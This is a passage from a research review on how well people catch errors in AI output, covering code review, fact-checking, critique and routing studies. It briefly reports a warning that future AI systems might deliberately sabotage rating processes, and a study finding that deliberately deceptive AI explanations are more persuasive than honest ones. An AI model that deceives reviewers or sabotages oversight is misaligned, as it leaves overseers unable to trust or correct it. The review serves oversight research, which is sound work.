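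By contrast, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) found that the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the appliance maker Beko adopted an AI reviewer. The time rose in two projects and fell by about half in the third, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the project. Developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved. One developer worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it", which would make them search less, as Tufano and colleagues suspected.

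Developers' own accounts of AI review are mixed. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025), nine experienced developers used an AI reviewer for fifteen days. Four said it saved them time, but the study had no unassisted arm and did not time the reviews. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews.

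Tool designers have responded to anchoring in opposite ways. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built at the car software company WirelessCar that answers only when asked, partly so that marked lines would not distract reviewers from the rest of the code. Ten developers tried this assistant and a version that presented its summary and concerns at the start. They generally preferred the second version, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The study had no unassisted arm and did not compare review times, so it does not show which version helps developers find more flaws.

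Meta has instead tried to direct reviewers' attention deliberately. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's existing AI reviewer commented too much on style and too little on correctness, security and performance, compared with what human reviewers care about. A new tool, Spotlight, ranks the few parts of a code change that most need a person's attention. Offline tests compared Spotlight with the older AI reviewer rather than with unassisted people, and measured the tool's response time rather than how long people took. The answer key consisted of problems that human reviewers had already raised, so a tool can score well even if it never directs people to the flaws they usually miss.

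## Studies that held reviewing time or effort equal

Reviewers in the contest-code test each had 20 minutes, while the summarization study recorded reviewing time without limiting it. In a much longer test, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) asked two groups to spend about 20 minutes checking each of 48 AI answers. They gave one group AI-written questions to guide the checking, but the questions did not improve accuracy. Wen and colleagues (2025) matched effort rather than time in their study of exam questions. When they compared critiques with votes that took about as much work, most of the critiques' apparent benefit disappeared.

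### Checking an AI answer for 20 minutes

Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a short version of the task reliably. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 questions, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Every question had two options, and experts confirmed which was right. The researchers reworded the law and surgery questions so that a web search would not turn up the originals.

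For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, moved the slider again, researched the question online without AI tools, and moved the slider one last time. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

Half of the participants also received six checking questions for each item, which GPT-4 had written about its own answer and marked as high, medium or low priority. In one item, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. The high-priority checking questions were about the exact meaning of each word, which a reviewer needs to know. Another was whether the opening words really mean "At the funeral, I", but both options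 begin with those words, so the answer could not help anyone choose.

These checking questions suggest where to look without claiming that anything is wrong there, so they are not quite critiques. They can waste a reviewer's time, but they can't outright assert a hallucinated problem. Because the control group also saw GPT-4's answer, the experiment measures the effect of adding the checking questions, not the overall effect of AI help.

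| Accuracy | With checking questions | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 106 participants | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| First wave (67 people) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39 people) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The researchers chose their sample size to have a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about four correct answers out of 48. The result was more precise than that. Judging from the spread of the scores, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 3 points worse to 1 point better, where one point is about half a question. Several null results in earlier sections left room for a useful benefit, but this one leaves very little. The interval reflects only chance differences between people, and a different set of questions could give a different result.

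A planned secondary analysis used the slider positions instead of the final verdicts. Participants' confidence in the right answers rose slightly less when they had the checking questions (p = 0.010). If the questions had any effect, it was probably slightly harmful.

Someone who copied GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 0.75. The two groups spent about 1,700 hours on research, at 20 minutes per question, and scored no higher.

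Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did the research without seeing any AI output. They averaged 0.73, but their scores varied far more than those in the main groups, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 0.04 to 0.06. Most people in the main groups ended up close to GPT-4's own score. Two of the ten scored 0.90 and 0.88, higher than all 106 participants who saw the AI's answers, and two others scored 0.50 and 0.58.

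This group's results don't show that GPT-4's answers were useless. The researchers did not assign people to the group at random, and with only ten people the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 82%. But if people can reach 73% without AI, their judgments would be a valuable second opinion. Suppose a person is right 73% of the time, GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would agree on about 62% of the questions, and their shared answer would be right 89% of the time. Somebody could study the remaining questions more closely. A reviewer who has already read the AI's answer can't provide this kind of independent check.

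### Why the checking questions did not help

Many of the checking questions were poor. Experts reviewed the 72 questions for the 12 items that GPT-4 got wrong, and approved 28 (39%) as likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. For Lojban, they approved only 4 of 18. Each item had at least one good question, but participants had to work out which ones were useful. GPT-4's priority labels helped somewhat. The experts, who could not see the labels, approved 22 of the 43 high-priority questions but only 6 of the other 29.

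The questions were unsurprisingly weak, since they came from the model that had just given the wrong answer. The study had no arm with expert-written questions, comparable to the near-perfect review in the experiment with professional developers, so it can't show whether good questions would have helped. It found that mediocre questions were not worth the time people spent on them, even though they took almost no effort to generate.

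The difference between the two waves may have a similar explanation. After the first wave, the researchers decided that their instructions and incentives were deficient and changed both. First-wave participants started a 20-minute timer before opening the question, so reading the AI's answer and the checking questions used up research time. Second-wave participants started the timer after they finished reading. The first wave therefore matched the groups on total time, while the second matched them on research time, which gave the group with checking questions slightly longer overall.

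In the Lojban example, the six questions total about 200 words and take roughly a minute to read, which is unlikely to explain much by itself. But people who followed up four unhelpful questions could have lost a large part of their 20 minutes, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that some did.

The pay also changed. First-wave participants earned $17.50 per question whether or not they were right. Second-wave participants also got $15 for each correct answer and could continue past 20 minutes, though few did. The researchers suggest that these changes encouraged everyone to search more thoroughly, which could have hidden any harm from the checking questions. But the control group scored 0.74 in both waves, so there is little sign that the bonus improved research in general.

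The checking questions may also have had the same effect in both waves. Their estimated effect was 3 to 4 points better in the second wave, but that difference has a standard error of about 2 points. The researchers had not planned the changes when the first wave began, and they describe the separate analyses as exploratory. The significant result in the first wave is a reason to test for harm again, but it doesn't establish that checking questions do harm.

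### Growing confidence in wrong answers

Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer between reading it and finishing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when each mistake cost them a $15 bonus.

The research had some value, as people moved toward GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. However, participants who had the checking questions moved toward wrong answers just as much as the control group did, and moved less toward right ones. The questions seem to have made people warier only of correct answers, whereas a reviewer needs to become warier of faulty work without becoming warier of sound work.

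Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. GPT-4's reasoning usually contains several claims, and many of them can be true even if the conclusion is false. A reviewer who looks up three true claims learns little about the faulty fourth one, but may come away feeling that the whole argument is sound. Twenty extra minutes can then make the reviewer's judgment worse, because they allow time to confirm more of the true claims.

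This is plausible, but the experiment does not quite prove it. A question that misleads GPT-4 may also mislead people who search the web without seeing GPT-4's answer, because the most prominent pages seem to support the wrong option. The ten participants without AI could have provided a rough test of this, but the paper does not report how they answered the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

### Talking to the AI instead

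In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 people questioned an AI model freely instead of reading a fixed answer. Each person got four two-option questions from similar fields and spent a median of about seven minutes on each. They were right 55% of the time before talking to the model, GPT-3.5, and 71% of the time afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, significantly more often than the participants (p = 0.007). In the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong, participants chose the right answer 72 times, and in 20 of those the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. Participants also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers. The half of participants who first read AI-written arguments for both options did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

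Older results had been more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with a model while answering four-option questions. On specialist exam questions, people alone and the model alone both scored 57%, and people with the model scored 75%. On questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, people alone scored 49%, the model alone 59%, and people with the model 77%. More elaborate prompting raised the model's scores to 66% on the exam questions and 67% on the story questions, still well below the scores of people with the model. The results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded a fifth person on each task who did better alone than the model.

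The story task had a five-minute limit with and without the model, so the comparison is time-matched, and a gain of 28 points is very large. But such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so unassisted people could only skim it, while the model had the full text. People in the research experiment had 20 minutes and a search engine, so they had much less need for a model that could process more text than they could.

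Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the 2022 data and found that people were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the model (p = 0.042, and p = 0.012 in a second dataset). On the story questions, conversation length made no significant difference. They suggest that people may have answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This could make a team more accurate than either member alone without anyone having to judge the model's reasoning.

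A rough calculation shows that the rule could explain the whole gain. Suppose people knew 43% of the exam answers and guessed among the four options on the rest. They would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 57%,

which matches the unassisted result. If they instead took the model's answer whenever they did not know, and the model was right on those questions as often as on all the others, they would score

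0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 75%,

which matches the assisted result. The same calculation for the story questions gives 72%, compared with the 77% that people achieved.

The calculation shows that the rule is enough to explain the gain, but not that people used it. The finding about conversation length is also weak evidence, because people presumably ask more about harder questions. Long conversations would then be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped. Comparing only reviews that took equally long has the same problem. But if the rule does explain the gain, the gain should shrink as models come to know everything their users know.

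### Critiques compared with a vote of equal effort

Because each final judgment drew on several people's work, Wen and colleagues counted all of that work, not just the last person's time. The first part of their study involved no AI. Some of their 32 graduates answered exam questions and explained their reasoning. Others read two such answers to a question and wrote a critique that ended with their own choice. Another person read both answers and two critiques, then gave a final judgment, which the researchers call a critique of critiques.

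This final judgment rests on two answers, two critiques and one last piece of work. If each step costs as much as answering a question from scratch, the total is

2 + 2 + 1 = 5 answers.

The fair rival is therefore an effort-matched vote among five people. Wen and colleagues also report an intermediate option in which people vote at the critique stage. Two answers and three critiques of them again cost five units. Each exam had 64 questions, and the percentages of correct answers were:

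| Exam | One answer | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques | Critique of critiques | Gain over one answer | Gain over vote of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 | 24.3 | 8.8 |
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 11.8 | 5.1 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 12.8 | 4.7 |
| Civil-service reasoning | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 | 16.2 | 2.3 |
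| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 14.7 | 1.6 |

In school mathematics, accuracy rises from 66.3% for one person to 90.6% for a critique of critiques, a gain of 24.3 points. A vote of five people, which takes equal effort, reaches 81.8%, so the gain over that vote is only 8.8 points. In figure reasoning, where people complete patterns of shapes, the same comparison reduces the gain from 14.7 points to 1.6, or one question in 64. Averaged over the five exams, the gain falls from 16.0 points to 4.5, so having more people work on the question would have produced more than 70% of the original gain.

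The remaining 4.5-point difference may well be real. If the two methods made independent errors, the standard error over all 320 questions would be about 3 points, which is too large to be sure. But critiques of critiques beat the vote in all five exams. If there were no true difference, all five would favor the same method only about one time in 16.

Most of this remaining gain comes from the first round of critiques. Taking a vote among three critiques of the same two answers works nearly as well as adding a second round, in which a critique of critiques replaces the third critique. Both methods use five units of labor, and their scores differ by an average of 1.6 points, or 5 questions in 320.

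Wen and colleagues also tested a third round, which took as much effort as seven answers, on two of the exams. It reached 93.8% in mathematics and 67.2% in English reading, compared with 85.9% and 57.0% for a vote of seven answers. But the best vote that took equal effort, held among people at one of the critique stages, came within 2.6 points of the third round in mathematics and 3.9 in English.

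### Does every step cost the same?

The match depends on the assumption that answering, critiquing and critiquing a critique all take the same effort. In mathematics, the recorded times for the three steps averaged 14.6, 14.6 and 15.5 minutes. A complete critique of critiques therefore took about 74 minutes of work and five answers took 73, so the assumption holds almost exactly.

The times match less closely in Chinese reading, where an answer took 17.8 minutes, a critique 13.9 and a critique of critiques 10.3. The whole chain took 74 minutes, while five answers took 89. A vote among four people would have been a closer match, so the table's comparison slightly favors voting. It also favors voting in the other three exams, but to a lesser extent.

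The study also favored critiques by requiring everyone to write out their reasoning so that people at later stages could examine it. Voters don't need to explain themselves, and they could probably have answered faster without the writing. If seven people could have voted in the time five took to write full answers, the vote in mathematics would have reached 85.9%, and the lead of the critique of critiques would have fallen from 8.8 points to 4.7.

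Practice could also have favored the later stages. People can only critique an answer after someone has written it, so they probably had more experience with the exams by then. The researchers also held feedback sessions during the work and used them to improve the procedure. Collecting new answers at the end and voting on those would have controlled for this.

The last person evidently noticed when the majority view on the page was wrong. Wen and colleagues calculated how that person would have scored by always adopting the majority view among the two answers and two critiques, choosing at random in a tie. The result was 81.3% in mathematics, well below the actual 90.6%, and 3 to 7 points below the actual scores in the other four exams.

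### When the AI writes the critiques

The researchers then had AI models write the answers and critiques, and people gave only the final verdict. They report no effort-matched votes for this part. They compare people with a single AI judgment at each stage, so the study can't show whether a vote among a few people, or among repeated AI answers, would have done as well.

Human labor was roughly equal across conditions because one person did one step in each. People took an average of about 23 minutes per question working alone, 20.6 minutes with two AI answers, and 19.7 minutes with two AI answers and two critiques. The nominal limit was 20 minutes, but the researchers enforced it through deadlines for whole batches of questions. Any improvement from the AI critiques would therefore have required no extra reviewing time on average.

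The improvement was very small, however. In three of the four combinations of exam and model, adding critiques to the AI's answers produced a total of 8 more correct verdicts on 192 questions. In the fourth, the English exam with the larger Qwen model, critiques reduced accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1%, a loss of 2 questions. Over all four combinations, people gained 59 correct verdicts from seeing the AI's answers and another 6 from seeing its critiques. Those 6 verdicts, out of 256, are a gain of 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.

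Adding critiques of those critiques reduced the number of correct verdicts by 6 in the first three combinations and increased it by 5 in the fourth. Overall, this made practically no difference, in contrast to the steady rise in the experiment with human-written critiques.

The fourth combination also weakens the case for complementarity. The AI scored 68.0% judging the same answers and critiques, 4 points more than people did. Across the four combinations, people beat the AI by an average of 2.5 points, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that recursive critique enables effective human oversight, partly because people were usually more accurate than the AI had been at the previous stage. But people had more material at each new stage than the AI had at the previous one, so it is fairer to compare them with an AI that has read the same material.

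The missing votes matter most for the AI's side of the comparison. The researchers removed questions that a model always or never got right, so the model's answers to the remaining ones varied between attempts. Using the most common of five AI answers would have required no human time, and it might have helped or hurt, depending on how often the model's usual answer was right. The researchers did calculate such votes on other tests, where AI models did all the work.

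### A planned trial with a locked first review

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* specifies a peer-review trial that would control for reviewing time better than either study. After the 50 students lock their unaided first reviews, they would all get a second period of the same fixed length, with AI comments given to a randomly chosen group.

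As a hypothetical example, suppose students find 40% of the major issues in their first review. In the second period, unaided students raise this to 48%, and students with AI comments raise it to 55%. Comparing only the assisted students' first and final reviews would attribute all 15 percentage points of improvement to the AI. But a second look accounts for 8 of those points, so the comments add 7. The debate experiment that had people answer twice had no group that answered the second time without help.

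The late draw also keeps students from knowing at the start that they will get AI help, which might lead them to put less effort into their own review.

The second, unaided look also controls for harm. People sometimes abandon a correct criticism when they reconsider it, with or without AI. The researchers plan to count how often this happens in both groups, so that they don't blame the AI for students' ordinary second thoughts. They also plan to count reports that contain a serious but unfounded criticism. They would treat the results as a preliminary sign of benefit only if students find more major issues and neither kind of harm increases beyond a margin fixed in advance.

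Students would not be able to question the AI about its comments. The researchers would first have experts judge AI comments on a separate set of manuscripts, then withhold the types of comment that proved unreliable or have a person confirm them. The trial would test this filtered list of critiques, which should contain fewer hallucinated problems than raw model output. Comments would not appear at the start, following the order of work that Tufano and colleagues recommended for code review, so the trial could not show whether comments shown at the start save time or narrow people's search.

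With 25 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a fairly large benefit. If the share of major issues that a student finds had a standard deviation of 15 points (again an invented figure), the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 points. Adjusting for scores on the locked first reviews can help, because those scores indicate which students were better reviewers to begin with. If first and final scores correlated at 0.7, the detectable difference would fall to between 8 and 9 points. This adjustment is safe, unlike adjusting for review time, because the AI cannot have influenced reviews that students locked before seeing its comments.

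Harms would be harder to measure. If 10% of reports in each group contained a serious unfounded criticism, the 95% interval for the difference would extend at least 8 percentage points either side of the estimate, so the trial could miss a substantial increase in such reports. According to the plan, a pilot of this size cannot establish that the comments are safe. The paper contains no results from the trial, which did not yet have ethics approval when the plan was published.

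## Fact-checking with AI help that is sometimes wrong

Recchia and colleagues found that people who research an AI's wrong answer can become more confident in it. If the AI is usually right, an average accuracy score can hide this harm, because the AI helps on many items and misleads on only a few. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately at Google DeepMind. Fact-checkers who saw an AI's reasoning and verdict became more accurate where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Quotations from web pages, without the AI's opinion, did not mislead them in this way. The most accurate method used people only for the sentences the AI was unsure about.

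### Ten groups of fact-checkers

Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences in the test came from answers to real users. Three specially trained fact-checkers had labeled every sentence, and their majority verdict was the answer key.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict.

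The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform, and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. In a first wave, 475 people worked without AI help but could search the web. They checked about 25 sentences per hour and were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. Even a majority vote among five or six raters was right only 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%).

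For the second wave, the researchers formed ten groups with different members. One worked unassisted, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower:

| What raters saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% |
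| Two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

The other five groups saw further combinations of reasoning, verdict and confidence. They all scored slightly higher than the unassisted group, but not significantly.

Only the group with search results and quotations did significantly better than the unassisted group (p = 0.023). But the researchers made nine such comparisons. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one p-value this low.

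Every kind of help made raters slower, and the study had no time-matched control, so some of the gain could come from raters working more carefully. Extra time is unlikely to explain all of it, though, because raters who saw only search results took the longest, and their accuracy was just 1.4 points above the unassisted group's.

### Gains where the AI was right, losses where it was wrong

On these 280 sentences, the AI's own verdict was right 60.5% of the time. Unassisted raters were right on 61.4% of the sentences that the AI got wrong. The paper shows most of the other split results only in charts, but its overall scores and regression coefficients allow a rough reconstruction:

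| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right (about 169) | AI wrong (about 111) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67% | 71% | 61% |
| Search results and quotations | 73% | 79–81% | 61–65% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 70% | 88% | 43% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict led raters to make about 28 more correct judgments where the AI was right and about 21 fewer where it was wrong. The net gain was 7 judgments out of 280, or 2.5 percentage points. The average changed little because these two large effects mostly cancelled out.

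The average also depends on how often the AI is right in a particular test. The help adds about 16 points on sentences the AI judges correctly and subtracts about 19 on those it gets wrong, so the gains and losses cancel out when the AI is right 54% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the two effects stayed the same, the average gain would be 13 points. The help would look excellent, but each wrong verdict would still mislead people just as much.

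Raters had read several warnings that the AI's output could be misleading. The researchers also offered some of them a bonus of an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the reasoning and verdict were still right on only about 40% of them. With bonuses in both groups, the advantage of search results and quotations shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant.

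Jain and colleagues interpret the results as showing that some kinds of help are more leading than others. A verdict with reasons gives raters a conclusion to adopt, whereas they have to judge a quotation for themselves. An AI critique is usually a verdict with reasons, since it contains a claim that something is wrong and an explanation of why. This interpretation fits the CriticGPT study, in which contractors with AI help reported more hallucinated problems than contractors without it.

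### Sending each sentence to a person or to the AI

In the other method, which Jain and colleagues call confidence-based hybridization, people don't see the AI's output at all in its basic form. If the AI's confidence is above a threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise people judge the sentence. The improvement over using the AI for everything is

gain = *s* × (*H* − *A*)

where *s* is the share of sentences that go to people, and *H* and *A* are the accuracy of people and of the AI on those sentences.

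With a threshold of 62%, people judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%. On these, a majority vote of the first-wave raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human votes for these sentences raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points (0.146 × the 10.8-point difference), from 87.7% to 89.3% (p = 0.012). This gain shows complementarity and took little human work. At the first wave's pace, voting required about 61 hours for the 280 sentences, compared with about 419 for all 1,918.

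The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

Routing can't correct mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence. The AI misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, none of which a human checked, and those mistakes make up around 60% of the errors that remained. Jain and colleagues also warn that future AI systems might deliberately sabotage the rating process, in which case a high confidence score wouldn't justify skipping the human check.

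People who saw AI help on every sentence were more accurate than unassisted people, but no more accurate than the AI. The researchers therefore combined AI help with routing, giving search results and quotations to the people who judged the low-confidence sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people judging those sentences had no help, a significant difference (p = 0.001).

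Practice may account for much of the apparent 2-point benefit, because the unassisted ratings came from the first wave, while the assisted ones came from a later round open to people who had already practiced the task. In a further wave, the researchers tested both groups again over the same period. Unassisted raters scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, and routing reached 90.3% without AI help and 90.5% with quotations.

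Experienced raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004) when they saw all the help, including the AI's verdict and confidence. A critique tool that helps newly hired reviewers could likewise make them less accurate a few months later, so researchers need to repeat the unassisted arm as reviewers gain experience.

### What routing implies for the model-alone arm

The AI scored higher than people overall (87.7% vs. 75.1%), but splitting the scores by the AI's confidence showed that people did better on 280 sentences. A developer who saw only the overall scores might have concluded that people were unnecessary. Researchers who include a model-alone arm should therefore report how people and the AI compare at different levels of the AI's confidence, as well as the overall score.

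The AI-only arm also needs enough computation for a fair comparison. Jain and colleagues compared people with the AI's most common verdict from up to 50 runs. A single run would probably have been less accurate and made human help look more valuable. In the contest-program experiment described earlier, the critic had only one attempt at each solution.

Assisted reviewers can be compared with the model alone, and also with a system that combines the model with people who never see its output. In the last wave of the DeepMind study, that system did as well as the one in which people had AI help. A study of critiques that omits this comparison may attribute to the critiques a gain that comes from having two independent judges.

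Routing would be harder to apply to flaw-finding, because a flaw that the model never mentions has no critique to score. Developers could accept a model's confident critiques automatically and have people check the doubtful ones, perhaps using something like the helpfulness scores from the 2022 summary study. But to find the flaws the model didn't mention, someone would still have to read the work, or the model would need to reliably estimate how likely it is to have missed something.

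### An earlier warning from 2023

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had already found the same pattern with an older model. They asked 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were true. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, a ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) explanation based on those passages, both, or two ChatGPT explanations arguing for opposite verdicts.

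People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those with passages and 74% for those with an explanation. The claims-only group had no evidence and was mostly guessing, so the group with passages is a fairer baseline for judging the explanation. The explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over the passages, but it cut the time per claim from 2.5 minutes to 1.0.

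The speed came at a price, which appears when the results are split by whether the single explanation reached the right verdict:

| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

People followed a wrong explanation 65% of the time. They spent about as long on those claims as on the others, so they apparently saw no reason to look more closely. When they were also given the passages, they took 2.7 minutes per claim, and the harm from wrong explanations did not fall significantly.

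Seeing both sides reduced it, but people also became less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for either verdict. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The supporting explanation only repeated that he was third, while the opposing one correctly put him fifth, yet some participants believed the supporting one.

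ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people who were given its explanation would have done slightly better by always copying its verdict. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then giving facts that supported it. If newer models contradict themselves less often, people will have fewer of these clues.

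### Do reviewers accept false critiques planted on purpose?

No human study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted false written critiques and reported how often reviewers accepted them. The closest is the teaching-video experiment behind *EduPanel*, which planted false scores instead.

In that experiment, 12 experts rated 12 videos on their own, then rated them again with an AI's scores in view. The researchers had changed 26 of the AI's scores by at least two points each, making 17 too harsh and 9 too generous. They told the experts to verify the output but didn't mention the changes. An overly harsh score resembles a false critique because it implies a fault that isn't there. The experts missed more than half of the planted errors. But missing a planted error is not quite the same as accepting the score, and a bare number may be harder to refute than a comment that names a specific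 flaw.

Older studies in other fields suggest that the acceptance rate could be high. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Comparing right with wrong suggestions doesn't show how well the readers would have rated those 12 mammograms with no suggestion.

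A false claim may also be more persuasive when it comes with reasons. In an experiment with 1,192 people, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that deliberately deceptive AI explanations influenced beliefs more than honest explanations or deceptive verdicts without explanations did. But the participants were judging whether information was true, not reviewing someone's work for flaws.

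Reviewers will encounter false critiques even if nobody plants them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran several AI systems on clean copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, and a panel judged the problems they reported. For most systems, fewer than 10% of reports overall were clearly false. But among the leading models' mathematical objections, 30% were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. Mathematical objections can take a long time to check, so this fits the concern in *FindTheFlaws* that AI help may be least reliable where reviewers find it hardest to judge. The benchmark did not measure how people responded to the objections.

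### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

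People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison slightly favors the solo performer, because the higher of two measured scores is sometimes partly luck. The comparison with people alone also showed signs of publication bias, so 0.64 may be too high.

The results varied widely, and two conditions made a clear difference:

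| Condition | Team compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People choose from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| People produce open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The AI alone is better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People alone are better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In one experiment, people worked on two tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate at both. Their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is lower than the AI's accuracy alone. Their accuracy at classifying birds was 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

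Some flaw-finding tasks resemble the conditions that the meta-analysis found unfavorable for combining people and AI. Picking the correct program from two and accepting or rejecting a listed critique are both choices between fixed options, while writing a full review is closer to creating open-ended content. The AI was also stronger than people in the CriticGPT study, where contractors' edits did not make its critiques more comprehensive. In the experiment with professional developers, people alone found slightly more planted flaws than ChatGPT did. The meta-analysis suggests that combining them should then produce a gain. The experiment found none, but it was too small to rule one out.

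Confidence-based routing gives people only the items on which they are likely to do better than the AI, deliberately creating the favorable condition. The meta-analysis contains little evidence on dividing work this way. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain was not significant. AI explanations made no significant difference either, but the analysis did not separate explanations that argue for a verdict from evidence that people can judge for themselves.

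Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, but the analysis can't show that the division caused them. Only 171 of the 1,955 results (9%) included a score for the AI alone.

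## Trials in peer review and court-file checking

People who review scientific papers have no list of flaws to look for, and nobody can tell them afterwards how many they missed. Two large AI conferences tested AI comments on real papers, one in a randomized trial, but neither counted how many real flaws the human reviewers found. A smaller trial, in which law students checked court files against fixed requirements, had an answer key. Students with AI help were more accurate, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and they took less time.

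### AI comments on reviewers' own drafts

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The researchers randomly divided the submitted papers into three groups and selected none of the reviews in the first group for AI feedback, half in the second and all in the third. This gave 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 controls.

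A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 posted comments on selected reviews about an hour after they were submitted. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, and reviewers could ignore them. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It commented on 18,946 reviews, usually three or four times each, and classified most of the other selected reviews as needing no comments.

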